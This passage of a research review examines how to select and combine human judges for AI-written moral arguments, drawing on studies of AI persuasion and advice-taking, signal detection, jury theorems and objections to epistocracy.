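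Danry and colleagues analysed reflection and validity separately, so they did not test whether reflective people were more sensitive to validity, which would be useful to know when choosing judges. Their data are public, so someone could easily check this, but they would also have to check the answer key. In the paper's example of a trivia item, "the black box in a plane is black" is labelled true and the explanation that it is bright orange is labelled deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

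### Ratings of AI moral reasoning

Studies of AI moral reasoning have mostly measured preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing that the language model GPT-4 had written some of them. According to *The Psychologist*, participants compared ten pairs of texts and tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. But the human texts came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings to writing style.

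*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of a professional philosopher, Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the ethics column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but not detectably more nuanced.

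Neither study can show who is good at finding flaws, because neither had right answers to score participants against. A participant who preferred GPT-4o's advice might have seen that its reasoning was better, or might have liked its tone or agreed with its conclusion. *A moral Turing test* had right answers, since its 153 participants had to say whether a person or an AI system had written each moral judgment. But someone can recognise AI prose without being able to tell whether its argument is sound.

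Reactions to AI moral advice also depend on the moral theory behind it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI, but they moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Since some of the traits also correlate with particular moral views, a correlation between a trait and ratings of AI moral advice would be hard to interpret.

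Rating an adviser highly does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants judged AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But participants donated about as much after talking to an AI system as after talking to a person or getting no advice.

### Moral advice with good, absurd or no reasons

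One experiment did vary the quality of AI moral reasoning. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had 663 people in the United Kingdom use a chatbot that recommended the selfish option in an everyday dilemma. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. A third of the participants read good reasons for the recommendation. Another third read the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

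The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as its advice seems good enough. They cite a similar result by Krügel and colleagues, who found that adding a short justification made no difference in a sacrificial dilemma.

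The evidence that good reasons don't matter is weaker than it sounds. The reported averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 9.9 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did (95% confidence interval for the difference: roughly −1 to 7). Good reasons could have doubled the recommendation's effect or added nothing to it.

Participants also rated the justification higher when it contained good reasons than when it contained none, but this difference in quality had little or no visible effect on their verdicts. This is another reason to ask evaluators to rate the reasoning itself. The experiment has no reported results for the four traits, and its bad reasons were so absurd that it could hardly have separated good judges from average ones.

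### Resisting persuasion by AI systems

AI systems can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to an AI system or a human persuader. In conversations about British policies, AI shifted attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each.

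Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether AI's advantage over humans depended on any of 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, some of them psychological. After correction for multiple tests, only two mattered. The advantage was larger among people who initially favoured the policy less, and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th). This analysis can't show which traits protect people from AI persuasion, because a trait that made people equally resistant to AI and human persuaders would not change the advantage.

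Their results on accuracy are more worrying for anyone who relies on human judges. The share of false claims in a conversation was barely correlated (.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. But participants were chatting in real time, while a paid evaluator can reread a text and look things up.

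Of the four traits, only need for cognition has evidence linking it to resistance to AI persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In the three experiments that measured need for cognition, participants were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded for each standard deviation they scored higher on the scale. Need for cognition was one of ten subscales, and after correction for multiple tests this result narrowly missed significance (p = .054), but a related result for changes in confidence was significant (p = .009).

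Someone who ignores all advice is perfectly resistant but not sensitive to argument quality. The signal detection formulas separate resistance from sensitivity if H is the share of people persuaded when the adviser argued for the right answer and F is the share persuaded when it argued for the wrong one. The table includes only cases in which the adviser disagreed with the participant.

| Adviser | Persuaded, right answer | Persuaded, wrong answer | Sensitivity (d′) | Leniency (c) |
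|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all four experiments | 81% | 71% | 0.32 | −0.72 |
| AI, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

People were lenient towards the AI and poor at telling when it was right. If a reader one standard deviation above average in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded by right and wrong answers alike, her d′, which measures how well she tells them apart, would be 0.30, practically the same as the average. Her c, which measures how strict she is, would rise from −0.72 to −0.59. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the adviser was right, but that doesn't show whether need for cognition helped more when the adviser was wrong.

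Confidence made more difference than the trait did. Among participants who were 50% sure of their initial answer, the AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Among those who were 90% sure, it was about 17 percentage points less persuasive when it was wrong, mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to persuade otherwise. Knowing the right answer helps people resist wrong arguments about physics, but an evaluator who is confident about euthanasia may just be attached to her opinion. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results extend to politics and ethics, where people hold strong views.

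Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did better on its questions at first, but were no harder to persuade. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a misleading explanation.

Without feedback, experience with a bad adviser did little to make participants warier. When nobody told them which answers were right, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. Landes and colleagues similarly found that giving bad advice did not detectably reduce a chatbot's later influence on moral judgments. People who evaluate moral arguments seldom get feedback, so they may not become warier with practice.

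How people use AI might predict their reliance on it better than general traits do. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that reliance on AI advice was highly correlated with how often people used such tools in daily life. An organisation could easily ask applicants how often they use AI, but frequent users may have good reasons to rely on it for tasks it does well.

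### Fluent writing and subtle flaws

In human writing, clumsy prose and careless reasoning often go together, so a reader who marks down clumsy arguments will be right fairly often. This shortcut fails when an AI system writes sound and unsound arguments in equally good prose. The table above is consistent with this explanation. People were better at telling whether human advisers were right than whether AI advisers were, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .27).

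Some of the advisers' mistakes were much harder to notice than others. Some people invented facts even when arguing for the right answer, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When the AI argued for the right answer, it made false statements in only about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for humans, and its false statements were harder to notice. In several conversations it said that Everest would be about 0.15 mm tall if the Earth were the size of a billiard ball, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Misleading statements, which are true but encourage a wrong conclusion, are even harder to notice. The two researchers who coded the conversations agreed less on these than on any other category.

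Length adds to the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to the length and speed of human messages, the systems were no more persuasive than coached debaters, and people's ratings of the systems' arguments fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that drop may be deserved, because a shorter text can contain fewer good arguments. But a judge who gives credit for the number of claims will often credit claims that nobody has checked.

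All this could make traits less useful for choosing judges. Suppose readers see pairs of arguments, one sound and one flawed, and have to pick the sound one. In the signal detection model, the share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the reader's sensitivity. If people high in some trait have a d′ of 1.5 for crude flaws and people low in it have a d′ of 1.0, they choose correctly 86% and 76% of the time. If polished writing removes two thirds of each group's sensitivity, these shares fall to 64% and 59%, and the high-trait group's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.

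A trait might instead predict performance better on AI-written text. If nearly everyone notices crude flaws, only subtle ones can reveal who reads carefully. The Finnish fallacy study is weak evidence against this, because its cognitive measures were most consistently related to rejecting the two easiest types of fallacy.

Fluent answers may also discourage people from admitting that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that mostly wrong AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgment, even when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers suggest that the advice's fluency, trust in the AI, or the ease of adopting a ready-made answer could explain this, but they did not test these explanations.

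Showing evaluators an opposing argument might improve their judgments more than selecting evaluators by their traits. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which the truth had a clearer advantage in debates than when a single model argued for one answer. There seems to be no published evidence on which traits make someone a good judge of such debates.

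### A direct test of the traits

A direct test would use AI-written ethical arguments on both sides of several issues, each in a sound version and a version with one planted flaw. Experts who disagree about the conclusion should agree that the planted step fails and that the other version has no comparable fault. Participants would read only one version of each argument, because comparing the two could reveal the flaw. They would rate the reasoning, mark the weakest step, and say separately whether they accept the conclusion.

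Researchers would also need to control the writing style. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would not decide which advice people found more useful. To test the effect of style directly, researchers could have one model rewrite every argument in both a plain and a polished style without changing its steps. Having half of the participants read the plain versions and half the polished ones could show whether fluency changes how well the traits predict sensitivity to argument quality.

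Before reading the arguments, participants would complete the four trait measures, tests of general ability and reading comprehension, and questions about their views on each issue.

The study would have to be large. With twenty sound and twenty flawed arguments, a person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.4. If true sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, the scores have a reliability of about .61. A true correlation of .30 with the 13-item AOT scale would then appear as about .21, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 170 people. If controlling for ability halved the correlation, the required sample would rise to nearly 700. Testing whether polished writing cuts the observed correlation from .21 to .07 would take about 720 people in each group. All participants should be supervised so that they can't ask a chatbot to find the flaws.

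## What a cut-off or a weighting would do to a panel

Even if a large study found a solid correlation between a trait and sensitivity to AI-written arguments, an organisation could not predict from that alone how much its panel would improve. The improvement also depends on how many applicants the organisation turns away, how it combines the judges' ratings, and what else correlates with the trait. Much of this can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

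### What a cut-off gains

Suppose that a trait and a quality, such as sensitivity to flaws, both follow bell curves and correlate at r. If an organisation admits the top share q of applicants on the trait, those admitted score i standard deviations above the average applicant on it, where

i = φ(t)/q

People who score above a cut-off on a test have an average score i standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, i is φ(t) divided by the share of people selected, where t is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the top quarter, t is 0.674 and φ(t) is 0.318, so i is 0.318 / 0.25, or 1.27. On the quality the test is meant to measure, the people selected average only r × i standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between test scores and that quality.

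| Share admitted | i | Gain in quality, r = .20 | Gain in quality, r = .40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| A quarter | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| A tenth | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| A twentieth | 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Making the cut-off stricter has diminishing returns. Admitting a twentieth of applicants instead of a quarter takes five times as many applicants for each place but increases the gain by only about 60%.

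In the Finnish fallacy study, the composite of four measures correlated at −.39 with accepting fallacies on one's own side and at −.11 with accepting those on the other side. If an organisation admitted the top quarter of applicants on the composite, average ratings of own-side fallacies (standard deviation 0.55) would fall by about 0.27 points, and ratings of other-side fallacies (standard deviation 0.41) by about 0.06. The gap between the two would shrink from 0.65 points to a little over 0.43, so the panel would be clearly fairer than the applicants, but about two thirds of the gap would remain.

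This is only an illustration, because it combines correlations averaged over single topics with standard deviations of ratings pooled across topics. Marin and colleagues also analysed the pooled ratings and found that the cognitive measures explained 21.5% of the variation for own-side fallacies and 5.7% for other-side ones, beyond what age and familiarity with argumentation explained. These percentages correspond to correlations of about .46 and .24. With those correlations, the gap would shrink to about 0.45, so the estimate hardly changes.

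The averages don't show how many individuals the cut-off would misclassify. With a correlation of .39, about 30% of the people admitted would be worse than the average applicant at rejecting own-side fallacies. The organisation would also turn away about 58% of the best quarter of judges.

A cut-off on AOT would also have the unintended effect of making the panel less religious. AOT correlates between −.25 and −.40 with religiosity on Stanovich and Toplak's scales, so admitting only the top quarter on AOT would lower the panel's average religiosity by 0.32 to 0.51 standard deviations. People of above-average religiosity would make up 30% to 37% of the panel instead of half. By the same arithmetic, AOT's correlation of −.38 with accepting fallacies implies a gain of 0.48 standard deviations in rejecting them, so the panel's religiosity could change about as much as its skill.

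### Weighting judges by their accuracy

An organisation could avoid turning people away by admitting everyone and giving better judges more weight. Suppose that each judge says whether an argument is sound or flawed, that the two are equally likely beforehand, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the panel is then most often right if a judge who is correct with probability p gets a weight proportional to

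w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The weight for each judge's vote follows from Bayes' rule. If a judge who is right 75% of the time calls an argument flawed, the odds that it is flawed triple, because she is three times as likely to call a flawed argument flawed as a sound one. When verdicts are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into a sum of weighted votes. Her weight is ln 3, or 1.10, and the weight of a judge who is right 60% of the time is 0.41, so the first judge's vote counts 2.7 times as much. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

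In Shapley and Grofman's example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best judges alone. With the weights, the panel is right 92.7% of the time. The two best judges decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

The exact weights matter less than they appear to in the formula, because many sets of weights give the same groups of judges a majority of the vote. In this example, giving the two best judges 47% of the vote each leads to the same decisions as giving them 26% each. But a small change in a judge's measured accuracy can change who decides. With accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to let the third judge decide alone. If the first judge's accuracy is 65% instead, simple majority is best. A judge whose true accuracy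 is 55% would score at least 65% on forty check items about 13% of the time, which could lead an organisation to choose simple majority by mistake and lower the panel's accuracy from 70% to 67%.

A trait score justifies only small differences in weight. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and a trait correlates at .30 with their accuracy. Someone one standard deviation above average on the trait would be right about 62% of the time, and should count only 1.2 times as much as an average judge. The forecasting researchers had known outcomes for tuning their weights. Without such outcomes, equal votes are a reasonable choice, especially since *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that ideal weights seem to improve little on simple majority in large groups.

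### Better judges or more judges

Instead of improving its judges, an organisation can hire more of them. The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, gives the benefit. If N judges (an odd number) are each right with probability p, independently of one another, a majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(N, h) p^h (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to N

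where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h judges out of N. With five judges at p = .60, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are .346, .259 and .078, which add up to .68.

| Judges | Majority right, p = .60 | Majority right, p = .65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 76% |
| 25 | 85% | 94% |

Raising everyone's accuracy by 5 points helps a panel of five about as much as adding eight unscreened judges, since a panel of thirteen judges at .60 is right 77% of the time. A trait test would probably raise accuracy by less. Under the same assumptions as before (a correlation of .30 and a standard deviation of 7 points), admitting only the top quarter would raise it by 2.7 points. A panel of five would then be right 73% of the time, about the same as a panel of nine unscreened judges.

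An organisation pays for a screening test once, but if it uses nine judges instead of five, it pays the extra four for every argument they read. Screening therefore makes more sense for a panel that will judge thousands of arguments than for one that will judge fifty.

Whether adding weaker judges helps a panel depends on how weak they are. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. Adding two judges who are right 65% of the time raises this to 81%, but adding two at 60% leaves it at 78%.

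### How shared moral views undo the benefit of numbers

All these figures assume that judges' errors are independent, which secret ballots do not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as shared misleading evidence, concepts or ways of seeing a problem. For judges of moral arguments, a shared moral outlook is an obvious common cause.

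Suppose every judge notices a flaw 45% of the time in an argument whose conclusion she accepts and 75% of the time in one whose conclusion she rejects. If she accepts the conclusions of half the flawed arguments and rejects the rest, she notices 60% of the flaws overall. The table shows how often a majority would notice the flaw on panels where everyone shares a view and on panels divided as evenly as possible (three against two, or thirteen against twelve). The columns refer to the larger group's view.

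| Panel | Flaws in arguments for that view | Flaws in arguments against it | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 judges, one view | 41% | 90% | 65% |
| 5 judges, divided | 63% | 74% | 69% |
| 25 judges, one view | 31% | over 99% | 65% |
| 25 judges, divided | 84% | 87% | 86% |

When all the judges share one view, a panel of twenty-five does no better than a panel of five. The twenty-five catch almost every flaw in arguments they dislike, but they miss even more flaws than the five do in arguments they like. The panel's overall accuracy would fall towards 50% as it grew. The judges on the divided panel are no more skilled, but that panel gets the full benefit of its size because their biases point in different directions.

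This makes the side effects of a trait test more serious. A panel chosen by AOT is somewhat more sensitive to flaws, but its members' views on religion, and perhaps politics, are more alike. When the panel judges an argument about euthanasia that starts from the sanctity of life, the loss of diversity could easily outweigh the gain in sensitivity.

Copying has a similar effect. Grofman and colleagues consider a large group in which each member would be right 60% of the time alone but has a 20% chance of following one opinion leader. If the leader is also right 60% of the time, so is the majority, however large the group, because the leader's followers nearly always decide the vote. A chatbot that evaluators consult could have the same influence, even if none of them knows that the others use it.

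Shared views also undermine one way to score judges without an answer key. Grofman and colleagues give a theorem that an organisation can use to estimate people's accuracy from how often they agree with the majority, but it works only if errors are independent. On a panel with one moral outlook, the people who agree most with the majority may just be the most typical members.

An organisation can partly correct for correlated errors when it combines the ratings. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members tend to err together, finding the best decision rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one voter with its own weight. For moral arguments, the organisation could average the ratings of people who accept a conclusion and those of people who reject it separately, then average the two results. The two groups would then count equally, even on a panel with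 twenty supporters and five opponents. This adds noise, because the average of five opponents' ratings is much less precise than the average of twenty supporters' ratings.

### A selection procedure built on planted flaws

Choosing judges by a work sample should improve a panel more than choosing them by a trait test. Suppose that applicants' true sensitivity (d′) has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a work sample of twenty sound and twenty flawed arguments measures it with a reliability of .61. Admitting the top quarter on the work sample would raise mean true sensitivity by about 0.50. Admitting the top quarter on the 13-item AOT scale, which we assume has a true correlation of .30 with sensitivity, would raise it by about 0.17. For judges with a neutral threshold, accuracy would rise from 69% to 77% with the work sample and to 72% with the AOT scale.

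The comparison overstates the work sample's advantage, because it assumes that finding planted flaws takes exactly the same skill as finding the flaws judges will meet later. But even if the two skills correlated at only .60, the gain would be 0.30, still well above the trait test's.

**Writing the arguments.** The test needs equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments on both sides of every issue, and the same types of flaw on each side. Marin and colleagues wrote one fallacy of each type for each proposal and one against it. If all the personal attacks supported euthanasia and all the slippery slopes opposed it, opponents of euthanasia would look more biased than supporters merely because slippery slopes were harder to recognise as weak than personal attacks.

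Experts who disagree about the conclusions must then agree on the answer key. When Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri required agreement among three scholars, they lost about half of their reasonable arguments and a sixth of their fallacies. At those rates, an organisation would need to draft about forty sound arguments and twenty-four flawed ones to keep twenty of each.

The organisation should score sensitivity and leniency separately and admit people by sensitivity alone, since it can probably correct leniency with feedback. It should not reject people for being more lenient towards their own side, because forty arguments on several issues are too few to measure this. The difference between a person's thresholds for the two sides would have a standard error of about 0.4, compared with an average bias of 0.66 in Hubeny and colleagues' headline study.

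**Balancing the panel.** Since the organisation can't reliably pick unbiased people, it should try to make their biases cancel out. To do this, it has to find out what they think about each issue, which takes very little time. Marin and colleagues asked participants to rate a proposal on three seven-point scales (bad to good, foolish to wise, harmful to beneficial), and the answers had reliabilities of .95 to .97. Applicants might hide their views if they thought the answers affected their chances, so it would be safer to ask after admission and to tell people that the panel needs both sides.

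A panel can be balanced between groups with almost no loss of quality. Suppose that two groups of equal size have average test scores a quarter of a standard deviation apart. A single cut-off that admits the top quarter of everyone would draw 58% of the panel from the higher-scoring group. Taking the top quarter of each group instead would balance the panel and lower its average score by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

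Balancing by party would not be enough, because a trait test can also select for political views within a party. Going by Pennycook and colleagues' data, the top quarter of Democrats on AOT would be about 0.64 standard deviations more liberal than Democrats in general. An organisation should therefore balance judges' views on the issue in question when it assigns arguments to them. The same judge might count as a supporter on euthanasia and an opponent on nuclear power.

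People on one side of an issue can be scarce. In the Finnish sample, the average attitude towards legalising euthanasia was 5.32 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 for cannabis. In a pool like this, the organisation would have to seek out opponents of euthanasia, and might need to go through churches or other groups.

**Checking with new arguments.** People who score well on a test have usually been a bit lucky. With a reliability of .61, the top quarter would score about 0.81 above the average d′ on the entry test but only about 0.50 above it on new arguments of the same kind. An organisation that relied on the entry scores would therefore overestimate its panel's sensitivity. A supervised check with new arguments would also reveal whether applicants had already seen the test or let a chatbot take it.

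The check should include some people who scored below the cut-off. Without them, the organisation could see that its panel performs reasonably well, but not whether the people it turned away would have done just as well. If it admitted every tenth applicant regardless of score, it could compare panellists above and below the cut-off after a few months and drop the test if both groups performed equally well.

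### The case for competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls proposed finding reasonable moral principles by examining the judgments of "competent moral judges". These judges must have normal intelligence. They must know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. They must be reasonable, which means that they follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider their opinions, and try to allow for their own biases. They must also understand other people's interests, if necessary by imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them.

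AOT closely resembles Rawls's idea of reasonableness, so his view gives some support for considering it when choosing judges. His view gives much less support for a strict cut-off on the CRT, because he thinks people of normal intelligence can have moral insight too. His standard also includes sympathetic understanding of other people's interests, which none of the four traits in this research covers. A judge who lacked it could overlook what is at stake for a patient or a colleague, so a panel chosen only for analytic skill could fall well short of Rawls's standard.

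Rawls also says that the definition of a competent judge must not depend on which principles she accepts. Otherwise it would be circular to support a principle by pointing out that competent judges apply it. A questionnaire can break this rule by accident, as the AOT items about revising "beliefs" may have done. The work sample is less likely to break it, as long as its answer key does not depend on a contested moral premise.

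Rawls adds conditions for the judgments themselves. The judge must not gain by deciding one way or be punished for deciding the other, and other competent people must reach the same judgment in similar cases. Paying evaluators according to how often they agree with their colleagues would violate the first condition by punishing disagreement. If a third of able judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third do not know, Rawls counts none of their judgments as reliable. This suggests that an organisation with a divided panel should record the disagreement instead of reporting whichever side had one more vote.

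### The objection that a test denies people a say

Political philosophers have argued about a similar proposal, epistocracy, in which more competent citizens have more political power. Jason Brennan defends a moderate version in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He argues that people have a right that any political power over them be exercised competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. People who rely on an AI system's moral advice could similarly demand that whoever approved its reasoning was competent to judge it.

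Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two objections that many democratic theorists consider decisive against epistocracy. One is that reasonable people will disagree about which citizens are more competent. The other, the demographic objection, is that even if everyone agreed, the competent group might have biases, perhaps unintended, that make its decisions worse. Both come from David Estlund, who accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who these people are, so those excluded could rightly object. Philosophers still debate this argument, which Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) criticises in *Estlund on Epistocracy*.

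Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a group that is unrepresentative in other ways. The AOT cut-off, which makes a panel less religious, is an example. Balancing views within the admitted group answers this objection only for the views that the organisation thought to measure. A test could still favour people with a university education or a particular first language, and these people may share assumptions that questions about euthanasia would not reveal.

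Balancing does not answer the complaint that excluded people have no say. How much this complaint matters depends on what the panel decides. Suppose an AI system advises a nurse to report a colleague, arguing that one medication error shows the colleague will harm patients, and that preventing harm matters more than keeping a confidence. Whether one error supports that prediction is a question about the argument, and people who disagree about confidentiality can agree that the evidence is too weak. Excluded people lose nothing when a judge notices this. The complaint matters more when the panel decides whether preventing harm outweighs keeping a confidence, because that is a question about values, and a high score on a test of planted flaws gives nobody special authority over it.

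The same difference matters for the jury theorem, which applies only if there is a correct answer independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, where logic determines the answer, with a parliament voting on health funding, where the answer also depends on normative facts. Some philosophers doubt that such facts exist. If they are right, there is no truth about which value should prevail, so a larger or better panel can't get closer to it.

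An organisation can separate the two questions on its rating form. A selected panel would mark steps that do not follow, evidence that does not support a claim, and considerations the argument leaves out. A broad sample of the people the advice affects, with no entry test and equal votes, would say which premises they accept and how they rank the values in conflict. If the organisation asks the selected panel only which answer is better, its ratings will mix both judgments. A developer who trains a system on those ratings will pass on the panel's values to everyone who asks the system for advice.

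It is not always clear whether a step in an argument is flawed or rests on a contested value. For example, whether a comparison between abortion and organ donation is misleading depends partly on what a person thinks matters morally about the two cases. One practical check is to see whether judges who are equally good at finding planted flaws divide according to their own views. A step that both supporters and opponents of euthanasia mark as weak is probably flawed. If only the opponents mark it, the step may rest on a contested value, or one side may be biased. The ratings alone can't distinguish these two explanations, but in either case the selected panel should not settle the matter by majority vote.
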